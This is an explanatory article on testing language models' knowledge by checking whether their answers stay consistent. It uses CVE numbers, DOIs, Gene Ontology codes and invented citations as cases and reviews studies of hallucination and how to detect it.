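# Testing what a language model knows by checking whether its answers stay consistent

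## Why ask a model for an identifier, and why ask twice?

Consistency testing is a way to find out whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned a particular fact or is producing text that only looks like one. The tester asks for the fact at least twice, usually changing the wording or circumstances in between, and compares the answers. This doesn't require an answer key, so the method also works on questions the tester can't answer. However, two answers can agree and both be wrong. Identifiers, the codes that databases give to their entries, are useful for studying the method because they do have an answer key, which lets a tester check how often consistent answers are correct.

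### Records and identifiers

A record is a structured description of one item in a database. An identifier is the code that the database assigns to exactly one record. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, assigns identifiers to software flaws. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique code for one specific vulnerability, which lets different parties know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2016-3722, for example, is a flaw in Jenkins, a server for building and testing software. According to the NVD's *CVE-2016-3722*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a user with several accounts could block logins by editing the "full name" field. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, print the fuller record from the code-hosting site GitHub: a title, the affected package, a severity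 of "moderate", a code for the type of weakness, a publication date and a description.

Scholarly papers have DOIs, or digital object identifiers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) has the DOI 10.1038/s41586-024-07421-0, and its record consists of the title, the four authors, the journal and the date. Each term in the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes and their products do, has a name and a unique seven-digit number, according to the Gene Ontology overview. GO:0001822 is the term "kidney development". The *kidney development* page in ZFIN, a zebrafish database, lists the synonym "nephrogenesis" and defines the term as the progression of the kidney from its formation to the mature structure.

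### How a model arrives at a code

A model that cannot search the web or query a database has nothing to answer from except its parameters, the numerical weights that it acquired in training. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and a code such as CVE-2016-3722 takes several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

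p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

This procedure does not distinguish a code that the training text paired with the record a hundred times from one that only has the right format, because the model produces both as a sequence of likely tokens.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose there are three candidates for the next digit, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely candidate approaches 1, even if it was only slightly more likely than the others.

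Suppose a model makes up a four-digit code, with the same odds for every digit. At temperature 1, the chance that two independent draws produce the same digit is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the whole code matches about 4.5 percent of the time (0.46⁴). At temperature 0.5, the whole code matches about 18 percent of the time, and at temperature 0 it matches every time.

### Why identifiers make a sharp test

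Most identifiers are arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), use that word for facts that no rule determines, so someone who hasn't seen such a fact can't derive it. Even complete knowledge of kidneys would not let a nephrologist work out the digits 0001822 in a Gene Ontology (GO) code. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) contrasts these arbitrary codes with gene symbols, which people deliberately choose to match the names of the genes. A model might arrive at a gene symbol by abbreviating the name, but it can't derive a GO number that way. If it produces the right number for a term, it has almost certainly learned the pair.

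An identifier is also right or wrong as a whole, and can be checked against a database. Comparing two CVE numbers takes no judgement, but free-text answers are harder to compare. The software Farquhar and colleagues used to compare answers treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as conflicting dates for the launch of a television service, though either would do for most purposes.

Some identifiers are partial exceptions because they contain information about what they name. A CVE number includes the year it was assigned or the year the flaw became public, whichever came first, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A model can often estimate that year from the software versions in the description, but other dates could mislead it. GitHub's record of the 2016 Jenkins flaw, for example, gives a publication date of May 2022. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification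 of diseases, the start of a code indicates the chapter, so the code for asthma, J45, begins with J like those for other respiratory diseases.

A DOI begins with a publisher's prefix. Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs for publishers, explains in *Constructing your identifiers* that it supplies the prefix and the publisher makes up the rest. The DOI Foundation's *Numbering* warns against inferring anything definitive from the string, but publishers' habits leave patterns in it. A later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), has the DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w. This DOI and that of Farquhar and colleagues' article have the same opening, followed by the last digits of the year. A model that has picked up this pattern can write more than half of a *Nature* DOI from the journal and the date,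 so only the remainder tests whether it has learned the particular article. Abdullah and colleagues scored CVE numbers strictly, counting the right year with the wrong number as false.

### Retrieval, confabulation and the pressure to guess

Retrieval means producing an answer from an association the model learned in training, as opposed to lookup, which means consulting an outside database. Confabulation means producing a plausible answer that no learned association supports. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower definition that an experimenter can observe. They define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and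 sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions.

They distinguish this from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. For example, if a much-copied web page pairs a flaw with the wrong CVE number, a model may retrieve that wrong number every time. A guess can also happen to be right, even though the model retrieved nothing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine why a model makes up a code when it could decline to answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

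Part of their explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. A birthday follows none, so everything depends on whether and how often the fact occurred. Here they borrow an estimate from Alan Turing: the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once indicates how likely the next observation is to be something entirely new. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent in their simplified setting, is

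err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the error rate, N the number of training examples, and sr the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match those of the training text. For a birthday |E| is 364. For a seven-digit code it can run into the millions, and the term 2/|E| all but disappears. The bound does not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that always replied "I don't know" would commit none, but its δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ down.

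Results for real identifiers are much as this argument predicts. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on the codes of all 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. GPT-4o got 17.8 percent right and Llama 3.1 405B got 16.7 percent. Biologists had never used 54.4 percent of these terms to annotate a protein, and the success rate for those unused terms was 0.4 percent. That implies a rate of between 35 and 40 percent for the terms in use. Exposure to the identifier predicted success far better than the term's length or its depth in the ontology did. Newer models may well have learned more of the codes, but the relevant result for the theory is that success depended on exposure.

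Rarity in the training text is probably only part of the reason models get DOIs wrong. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues concede that few references should appear only once, since authors, journals and servers all mention a publication, yet invented references have been a notorious failure. They suggest that the network itself may be at fault, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

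Later training could teach a model to abstain rather than name an identifier. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Their 2026 article shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made many fewer errors. This argument from incentives does not prove that scoring caused any particular model to guess. A tester can also create the same pressure with a single prompt. Hier and colleagues told their models to return only the code, which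 ruled out answering "I don't know".

### Four properties of an answer

An answer can be well formed, exist in the database, be accurate, and be consistent with another answer. These are four separate properties, though people tend to confuse them. Suppose a tester describes the Jenkins flaw and the model answers CVE-2016-13580. That answer is well formed, but Abdullah and colleagues generated the number with a script and kept it because they found no such entry in the National Vulnerability Database.

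The answer CVE-2016-13580 is well formed. It has the prefix, a year and at least four further digits, as the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change* requires, and even the year is right. But accuracy means agreement with the authoritative database, which doesn't contain that identifier and lists the vulnerability as CVE-2016-3722. If the model gives CVE-2016-13580 again the next day, its answers are consistent but both are inaccurate. If it gives CVE-2016-3722 instead, the second answer is accurate but the pair is inconsistent. If it gives another vulnerability's identifier, that answer is well formed and exists in the database but is still wrong.

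An accurate identifier must exist, and any identifier that exists must be well formed. Consistency isn't part of this sequence because it is a property of two answers, not one, and a tester can measure it without checking the database.

It can be unclear whether a CVE identifier exists. The CVE Program marks a number "RESERVED" when an organisation has claimed it but not yet published the details, and the National Vulnerability Database shows an entry only after publication, so a number that is missing today may appear later. A number marked "REJECT", perhaps because it duplicated another, stays on the list but is not an accepted record. Anyone who tests a model with fake identifiers should record the date they checked them.

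### Three ways of asking twice

The simplest way to ask twice is to repeat the prompt in a fresh session, as with Kalai's birthday. This is informative only if the temperature is above zero, because at zero even a guess tends to come back unchanged. A paraphrase test repeats the question in different words or in another language. It can expose a guess even at temperature zero, because new wording shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers.

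A round-trip test feeds a model's output back to it. In the forward step of the test by Abdullah and colleagues, the model receives a CVE number and writes a record for it, with a title, affected product, severity, weakness code, date and description. The backward step runs in a separate session so that the original number is out of view. The model receives the record and must reply with only the CVE number. The tester then checks whether the two numbers match.

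All of these tests assume that a stored association should persist across a new seed, a new wording or a reversal of the question, while a guess should vary because nothing fixes it to one value. Each record has only one identifier, so when two answers give different identifiers for the same record, at least one is wrong. The model was probably guessing, though there are other possible explanations.

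A match is stronger evidence that the model has learned a code when guesses rarely repeat. Suppose a model has learned one code in five, close to what Hier and colleagues found for GPT-4o, and never abstains. Suppose it gives a learned code both times in 95 percent of cases, and its guesses repeat as often as the four-digit numbers above. At temperature 1, where 4.5 percent of guesses match, about 84 percent of the matching pairs come from learned codes. At temperature 0.5, where 18 percent of guesses match, that share falls to about 57 percent, even though the model has learned the same codes.

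## What happened when a model was asked to identify records it had written?

Abdullah and colleagues ran their round-trip test on ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They gave ChatGPT 100 advisories (the published records of vulnerabilities) that it had written for real CVE numbers, and it named the original number for one of them. They do not state which version they used, so the result describes ChatGPT as it was publicly available at the time, several generations before the models of late 2026. The result is also a less direct measure of consistency than it seems, because in most cases the error had already occurred when ChatGPT wrote the advisory.

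### How the test worked

The team downloaded GitHub's full set of security advisories and picked 100 at random. They added 100 non-existent numbers from their script and typed the prompts into ChatGPT by hand. People use ChatGPT as a database, though the team acknowledges that a language model is not one. They cite a Reddit discussion about users who asked ChatGPT for details of CVE numbers, including reserved ones.

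The forward prompt listed the parts of the advisory as labels for the model to fill in, and ended with an instruction to return only the labels. The model gave more detail when a prompt explicitly instructed it to mention the affected product, and its answers were often vague without such instructions. The final prompt therefore pushed the model to give the kind of specifics that make an advisory look real, whether or not it had learned any such details.

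The team used the backward prompt on three sets of 100 advisories: the GitHub originals, those ChatGPT had written for the same real numbers, and those it had written for non-existent numbers.

One person rated everything. The rater called an advisory "reliable" if somebody might believe it and "unreliable" if it was implausible or contradicted itself. For real advisory numbers, the rater also compared ChatGPT's description with the original on a five-step scale from "totally different" to "similar". Each row of the table covers 100 items.

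| Input | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Write the advisory | 96 credible; 95 totally different from the original, 3 quite different, 2 somewhat different |
| Non-existent numbers | Write the advisory | 97 credible |
| Non-existent numbers | Detect that the number is fake | 0 detected |
| GitHub's advisories | Name the number | 94 right |
| ChatGPT's advisories for real numbers | Name the number | 1 match with the original number |
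| ChatGPT's advisories for non-existent numbers | Name the number | 10 answers exist in the database |

### Credible advisories for the wrong vulnerabilities

The 96 and 97 percent figures measure how well ChatGPT imitated the form of an advisory. Abdullah and colleagues count it as an inconsistency when, for example, the publication year differs from the year in the CVE number. Under that rule, GitHub's genuine record of the Jenkins flaw CVE-2016-3722 would count as unreliable, because its publication date is in 2022. The rating therefore has little to do with truth, so it is unsurprising that real and non-existent CVE numbers scored almost the same.

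Comparing the descriptions with the originals tests whether they are true, and ChatGPT failed this test almost completely. None of its 100 descriptions reached the top two steps of the scale, "quite similar" and "similar". The two best had significant connections to the original but differed in details or structure. A second rater might have rated a few descriptions one step higher or lower, but that would hardly change the overall result.

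Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) give an example of such an answer from another model in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, how an attacker could exploit CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in a newsletter plugin for the website software WordPress that lets an outsider add commands to a database query. Gemma incorrectly described a buffer overflow in a specific network service of VMware ESXi, a system for running virtual machines. It repeated this account when the researchers added a general definition of a CVE to the prompt.

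Such text burdens the people who must check it. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on cURL, an open-source project that paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. By the middle of 2025, about 20 percent of the reports it received were low-quality AI output and only about 5 percent were valid. In January 2026, cURL's founder announced that the payments would end. Triage staff used to treat a clear, well-structured report as a sign of careful work, but this is a much less useful sign now that models can write such reports.

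ChatGPT's failure to flag any of the 100 non-existent numbers is harder to interpret. Abdullah and colleagues write that they asked the model whether each number was real or fake, but neither of the prompts they print contains that question. If the zero comes from the advisory prompt, the instruction to return only the labels discouraged the model from objecting. If it comes from a direct question, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT called the real numbers real, which is not reported. A model that answered "real" every time would detect no fakes, and so would one that had some ability to tell them apart but a strong tendency to answer "real". The researchers interpret the result as a lack of expressed uncertainty, not as complete failure.

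### Splitting the round trip into its two steps

A round trip can fail in either step, and a single match rate does not tell them apart. Let f be the share of advisories that the model writes faithfully in the forward step. Let b be the share of those faithful advisories for which it then names the original number. Finally, let g be the share of the unfaithful advisories that lead back to the original number anyway, by luck or for some other reason. The match rate m is then

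m = f × b + (1 − f) × g

The GitHub originals are faithful by definition, and ChatGPT named the right number for 94 percent of them, so 0.94 is an estimate of b. That estimate may not be sound, but suppose it is. The value of f depends on how closely a description must resemble the original to count as faithful. If all five descriptions with any connection to the original count, f is 0.05 and the first term is 0.05 × 0.94, or 4.7 matches in 100. If only the two "somewhat different" ones count, it is 1.9 matches in 100. If none count, the first term is zero and any match must come from g.

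The one observed match is about what one would expect from a model with an excellent backward step. A perfect backward step would have raised the most generous of these predictions only from 4.7 matches to 5. If the forward step had written 90 faithful advisories in 100, the same excellent backward step would have produced about 85 matches. The 1 percent match rate therefore mostly reflects the failure of the forward step, which the comparison with the original advisories had already exposed before anyone asked for a number.

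For the other 95 advisories, the correct answer depended on what ChatGPT had written. If it had invented a vulnerability that does not exist, the only correct reply was that there is no such record, but the backward prompt asked only for a number. If the invented advisory happened to fit another real vulnerability, the correct reply was that vulnerability's number, which the test would have scored as inconsistent. Gemma's VMware story could be such a case, because a security expert who recognised an older ESXi flaw in it would name that flaw and fail the round trip. Abdullah and colleagues did not check whether the invented advisories matched other entries in the database, so readers cannot tell from their figures how many of the 99 mismatches were correct answers to the question the model received.

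The backward step does help distinguish learned errors from invented answers. A model that had learned a false pairing could write the wrong advisory for a number and then return to the same number from that advisory, passing the test with a false belief. With only one match in 100, such stable false pairings must have been rare, at least ones the model could use in both directions. ChatGPT seems to have made up most of its advisories on the spot, which fits the definition of confabulation better than that of a learned error.

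The written advisories also contained a clue to the CVE number, because a credible advisory had a publication date that agreed with the year in the number. The model could therefore often copy the year from the date without having learned anything about the vulnerability. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that later work might give partial credit, but in a round trip, credit for the year would mostly reward the model for reading the date.

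According to the study's tables, the round trip failed 99 times in 100. The abstract can give the impression that it succeeded 94 times in 100, because the researchers describe handing the generated advisories back to ChatGPT and then report that it produced a fake number "in 6% of cases from real advisories". The 6 percent is for the GitHub originals. "Fake" is also too strong, since the tables count any wrong number as false, including one that belongs to another vulnerability.

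### Did ChatGPT really recognise 94 percent of the real advisories?

Across the same 100 pairs, ChatGPT never wrote a description close to the original when given the number, but it named the number 94 times when given the original advisory. Models can learn an association in one direction and fail to produce it in reverse, so such a contrast is possible, but this one is large enough to warrant checking what the model's input contained.

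The example advisory that Abdullah and colleagues print begins with the line "cve_id: CVE-2016-3722". They do not say that they removed this line before asking ChatGPT for the number. If they left it in, the model only had to copy the answer. The advisories that ChatGPT wrote had no such line, because the forward prompt did not ask for one. The gap between 94 percent and 1 percent could then arise largely because only one set of advisories contained the answer.

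The six errors count against this explanation, since a model that copies a number from the first line of a short text should almost never get it wrong. Perhaps the researchers removed the line and ChatGPT recognised most of the advisories. CVE descriptions appear on many websites in nearly identical wording, which gives a model more chances to learn which number belongs to which description than it gets with an obscure Gene Ontology term. Even so, 94 percent for a random sample of GitHub's advisories is far above the 17.8 percent that Hier and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on Gene Ontology codes. The team published a replication package on GitHub, but the paper alone does not establish which explanation is correct.

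Other researchers do say they took this precaution. *From Description to Score*, a 2025 paper on predicting the severity of vulnerabilities, describes removing CVE identifiers from the descriptions to limit direct memorisation. In *HackerSignal* (2026), a benchmark for linking security texts to CVE entries, the researchers took 1,964 hacker forum posts that cited a CVE and masked every number before testing whether search software could find the right entry.

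*HackerSignal* also gives a reason to doubt that descriptions alone would allow a rate near 100 percent. Its software searched 340,536 descriptions from the National Vulnerability Database, so it did not rely on memory. One recurring cause of error was a generic description that fitted several vulnerabilities of the same type. Even a model that had memorised the whole catalogue would have to guess which vulnerability such a description referred to. GitHub's advisories are easier to identify than forum posts because they usually name a product and its versions, but some products have several similar flaws in the same release.

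ChatGPT may also have reached 94 percent by searching the web. Abdullah and colleagues do not mention whether it could search, and if it could, it had no need to recall the number. The forward results make this less likely. Searching for a published CVE number normally turns up its description, yet ChatGPT wrote a totally different one in 95 cases. Fayyazi and colleagues did find that ChatGPT's search tool often returned entries with the same final digits but a different year. But they saw this with numbers that did not exist, so such errors would not easily explain 95 failures on numbers that did.

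### Why 10 percent may be no better than chance

When ChatGPT received the advisories it had written for non-existent CVE numbers, 10 of the 100 numbers it returned were in the database. Abdullah and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the model cannot produce valid CVE numbers. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often a made-up number would be in the database by chance.

By a rough estimate, a CVE number drawn at random would exist about 11.5 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent that the researchers observed. Fayyazi and colleagues report that the catalogue grew to more than 300,000 entries between 1999 and 2025. If a guess consists of a year from 1999 to 2024 and a running number of up to five digits, there are 26 × 99,999 possibilities, or about 2.6 million. The share would have been slightly lower in mid-2024, when the catalogue was smaller.

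However, neither a model's guesses nor the catalogue's entries are spread evenly across the possible numbers. *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024), a study of the database's users, describes the digits after the year as a continuous count for that year, so low numbers are more likely to exist than high ones. Suppose a year has 20,000 entries, numbered from 1 to 20,000 without gaps. Every four-digit guess for that year would exist, but only about 11 percent of five-digit guesses would. Real years do have gaps, and the researchers' script found unused numbers such as CVE-2021-6365. Even so, the chance rate depends heavily on whether a model prefers four digits or five, and on which years it picks.

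For this reason, the 10 percent could be above chance, at chance or well below it. The researchers generated the fake numbers with a script and discarded any that turned out to exist. The share discarded would have given a first estimate of the chance rate, but they do not report how many they discarded. They also do not report how often ChatGPT, given an advisory written from a non-existent number, returned that same number. This would have been more useful, because such a match could not come from a learned record and would help to estimate g, the rate at which unfaithful advisories lead back to their number.

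An existing number was no better an answer here than a non-existent one. The advisory had started from a number with no vulnerability behind it, so an existing number would usually attach the invented description to an unrelated flaw. A reader who looked up the number would find an entry and might not check further.

### What later models recall

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the recall of CVE numbers under clearer conditions. The benchmark measures how well AI agents write checkers, programs that search source code for a given kind of flaw. To find out whether models recognised the vulnerabilities in it, the researchers showed two models only the code from before the repair for 100 of them, up to 16,000 characters at a time. The input included no CVE label, web address or description of the flaw. The models had no tools and ran at temperature 0. The prompt told them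 to name the CVE only if they recognised the specific case, and otherwise to reply "unknown".

Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in May 2026, named the right number for 10 percent of the cases. An August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 8 percent. The researchers then replaced names in the code, such as function and variable names, with other meaningful names and removed remaining hints about where the code came from. The flaw and the program's behaviour stayed the same, but recall fell to 1 percent for both models. The models had apparently recognised familiar software by the names in its code rather than by the flaw.

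These figures do not refute the 94 percent from 2024. Raw code is a harder cue than an advisory that names the product, its versions and the type of flaw, and a model may have seen the number far more often beside the advisory than beside the code. The newer test avoids the main ambiguities of the older one, since its researchers state that they kept the number out of the input, withheld search and let the model abstain. Nobody seems to have published the same test with advisory text on a model from 2026.

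Nearly all the entries in the benchmark were public before the two models came out, so the models may have encountered the vulnerabilities despite their low recall. He and colleagues warn that a failure to recall a number does not prove a lack of exposure. Low recall is also a poor guide to how well a model can work with a flaw. When the researchers changed the names in the code, the models could name almost none of the flaws, but the share of tasks for which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a successful checker fell only from 42 to 39 percent, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it fell from 54 to 52 percent.

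There is less evidence on the forward direction. Fayyazi and colleagues gave three open models the numbers of 500 serious vulnerabilities, 50 for each year from 2016 to 2025, and asked how an attacker could exploit them. Without a description, the models often invented an account or stayed vague, but the researchers do not report what share of the answers was right. They estimated how much each answer drew on the model's internal knowledge and found roughly the same level for every year, including 2025, which came after the models' training data ended. If the models had recalled the older vulnerabilities well, one might expect that level to change in 2025. This is weak evidence of poor recall, because the measure estimates where an answer's words come from, not whether they are true.

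Recall from training is harder to isolate when an agent can search the web. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, and its audit of 124 successful runs found six in which the agent named a CVE or GitHub advisory number. In three of the six, the agent had fetched a public advisory during the run. In another, the agent named the same vulnerability without fetching anything. In the remaining two, the agents named real vulnerabilities in the app wallabag, but not ones they had exploited. The agents could read the apps' source code in all six runs, so a number given without a web search did not necessarily come from training.

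None of these tests measures how often current models make up CVE numbers. He and colleagues count wrong numbers, refusals and "unknown" all as failures to recall, so a model that abstained 90 times would receive the same score as one that invented 90 numbers. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of models that write rules for detecting network intrusions, found negligible hallucination rates with prompts based on CVEs, but those prompts supplied the CVEs, so the models did not have to remember them. Ding and colleagues propose a benchmark that would come closer, mixing reports on verified vulnerabilities with fluent ones that cite non-existent CVEs or invent a route to an exploit. One variant would remove the identifiers so that a system had to judge the technical content. They have specified how to build and score the benchmark but have not yet published results.

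## Can a model's answers about its own citations reveal which ones it invented?

A model that lists papers on a topic may include some that don't exist. Agrawal, Mackey and Kalai (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether asking the same model further questions could identify the invented ones without a search engine. This separated real titles from invented ones fairly well with GPT-4 and less well with two older models. It probably worked partly because the real titles were well known, and models recall well-known papers far better than obscure ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) published a later version under the same title.

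### How the team collected and labelled the titles

The team tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4, ChatGPT (gpt-35-turbo) and the older text-davinci-003 (Davinci). They drew 200 topics at random from the 543 third-level headings of a standard subject index for computer science. For each topic, they asked each model, at temperature 1, to list five existing references by title only. If a model did not return five titles, they ran the prompt again. Each model therefore produced 1,000 titles, with five for every topic even if it had learned fewer.

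The team then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks, labelling it real if the search returned anything and invented if it did not. The search was a substitute for checking whether the title had occurred in the training data, which they could not inspect. They considered this reasonable because publishers want people to find their titles.

When the researchers checked 120 titles by hand, the vast majority of the labels were right. The method wrongly labeled ChatGPT's "Linear logic and its applications" as real because those words form part of a longer title, "Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications". It also wrongly labeled GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as invented, although the manual search found a work with exactly that title.

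### Direct and indirect queries

A direct query asks whether a title exists. The team tried three versions. In the simplest, they asked for a yes or no about the title alone. In another, they presented the title as an assistant's earlier answer. In the longest, they showed all five titles from the original list, said that a language model had generated them, and asked about one. The added context was meant to counter some models' tendency to presume that a title is real when a question simply names it. The team ran each version 10 times at temperature 1 and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

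An indirect query asks about a detail of the item, in this case who wrote it. The team asked this in three separate sessions, because a model would tend to repeat its earlier answer within one conversation. The same model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100 percent. The title's score was the average over the three pairs.

The idea comes from police interviews. Two witnesses can both say "yes" when a detective asks whether the suspect had a gun in his right hand, even if neither saw it. If the detective asks each of them separately what the suspect was holding, they are unlikely to invent the same details.

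The same reasoning applies to a model's guesses. Suppose a model says "yes" to 80 percent of questions about plausible titles, whether or not the papers exist. Two sessions will agree about an invented title 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), usually on the wrong answer. If the model is instead asked to name the authors and picks from 50 equally likely lists, two sessions will agree only 2 percent of the time.

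Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered "yes" to eight of the ten direct queries, for a score of 0.8. It was then asked for the authors in three separate sessions. It named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein in one, Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in the last. The lists share no names, so all three overlaps and their average are zero. This indirect score correctly indicates that the model invented the title, even though the direct score suggests it is real.

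GPT-4 also listed "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning", a real textbook by Christopher Bishop. The book's indirect score was 1, which is possible only if the model judged all three answers to be the same. Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. For example, if two answers match and one differs, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33.

### How well the scores separated real from invented titles

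A tester who uses these scores has to choose a cut-off. An ROC curve shows the share of real titles and the share of invented ones that would be accepted at each possible cut-off. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

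| Model | Invented titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 73.6% | Indirect query, though it helped little |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect query |
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Simplest direct query (AUC 0.887), about level with the indirect query (0.878) |

Most of the direct queries were of little use for ChatGPT. All the methods worked for GPT-4, and the difference between the best two was well within the margin of error. Averaging the indirect score with the mean of the three direct scores gave the best results for every model, as one would expect if the two kinds of question fail on different titles.

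Agrawal and colleagues also print the indirect scores of random samples of 30 real and 30 invented titles for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Twenty-three of ChatGPT's invented titles scored zero, but so did eight of its real ones. These samples imply an AUC of about 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for GPT-4, though the estimates are rough because there are so few titles.

A strict filter that kept only titles with a perfect score would retain 19 of GPT-4's 30 sampled real titles and 1 of its 30 sampled invented ones. GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its references overall, so the filter would reduce the share of fakes to about 4 percent, but it would also discard more than a third of the real references. For ChatGPT, the same filter would leave about 12 percent fakes and discard nearly two thirds of the real references.

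Such filters are still necessary with newer models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 375,440 citations from 13 models in 40 areas of computer science and found that 14 to 95 percent were invented, depending on the model.

### Does the model "know"?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie more in how a model generates text than in what it has stored. The models invented titles when prompted for five, yet their later answers contained information about which titles to distrust. In the 2024 version, they write that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references.

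This is an unusual sense of "knowing". Three conflicting author lists are good evidence that the model has no firm association between the title and any authors, but the evidence appears only when someone compares the separate sessions. A direct query comes closer to what people normally mean by knowing, because the model has to give a verdict within one session. GPT-4 did about as well on direct queries as on indirect ones, so its results are the main evidence for knowledge in the ordinary sense.

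A model can also answer consistently about an invented title because it resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" and twice named John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Many of the invented titles combined existing ones, so these are not isolated cases. Conversely, a real title can look invented if the model has learned the title but not who wrote it. "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization", which GPT-4 generated, is a real title but had an indirect score of zero.

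The test is easier than it looks because the models generated the references themselves, and the real ones in the printed samples include many standard textbooks and popular works, such as *Database System Concepts* and *The Emperor's New Mind*. The AUC therefore largely measures whether the method can distinguish famous books from invented references. If a tester chose real papers at random from a library catalogue, the method would probably give many more of them scores typical of invented references.

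Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for signs of such knowledge inside a model. They ran generated references back through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, and recorded its activations. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether a particular field of the reference is wrong. Probes tested on the field they were trained on reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. When the team tested a probe on a different field, such as a title probe on DOIs, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to the chance level of 0.5. The model's activations apparently contain separate signs of error for different fields and no general marker for an invented reference.

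Even the results within a field don't prove that the model has information about its own ignorance, because invented references also differ from real ones in their surface features. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) trained a classifier on features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. It reached an AUC of 0.876 without access to any model's activations. Chen and colleagues' probes may partly detect the same features. However, suppressing a small set of neurons linked to the errors made the model's citations more accurate, which is hard to explain if the probes found only surface patterns.

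### Why famous papers are easier to recall

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models favour famous work. They gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and other details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each. About 43 percent of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a record in their database. Of those matches, around 90 percent were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and more than 60 percent were in the top hundredth.

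Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, related recall to the size of the model and the popularity of the topic. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works. Software compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with several databases, and a field that contradicted them counted against the reference. The quality score, between 0 and 1, also reflected relevance.

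For 16 models from four families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

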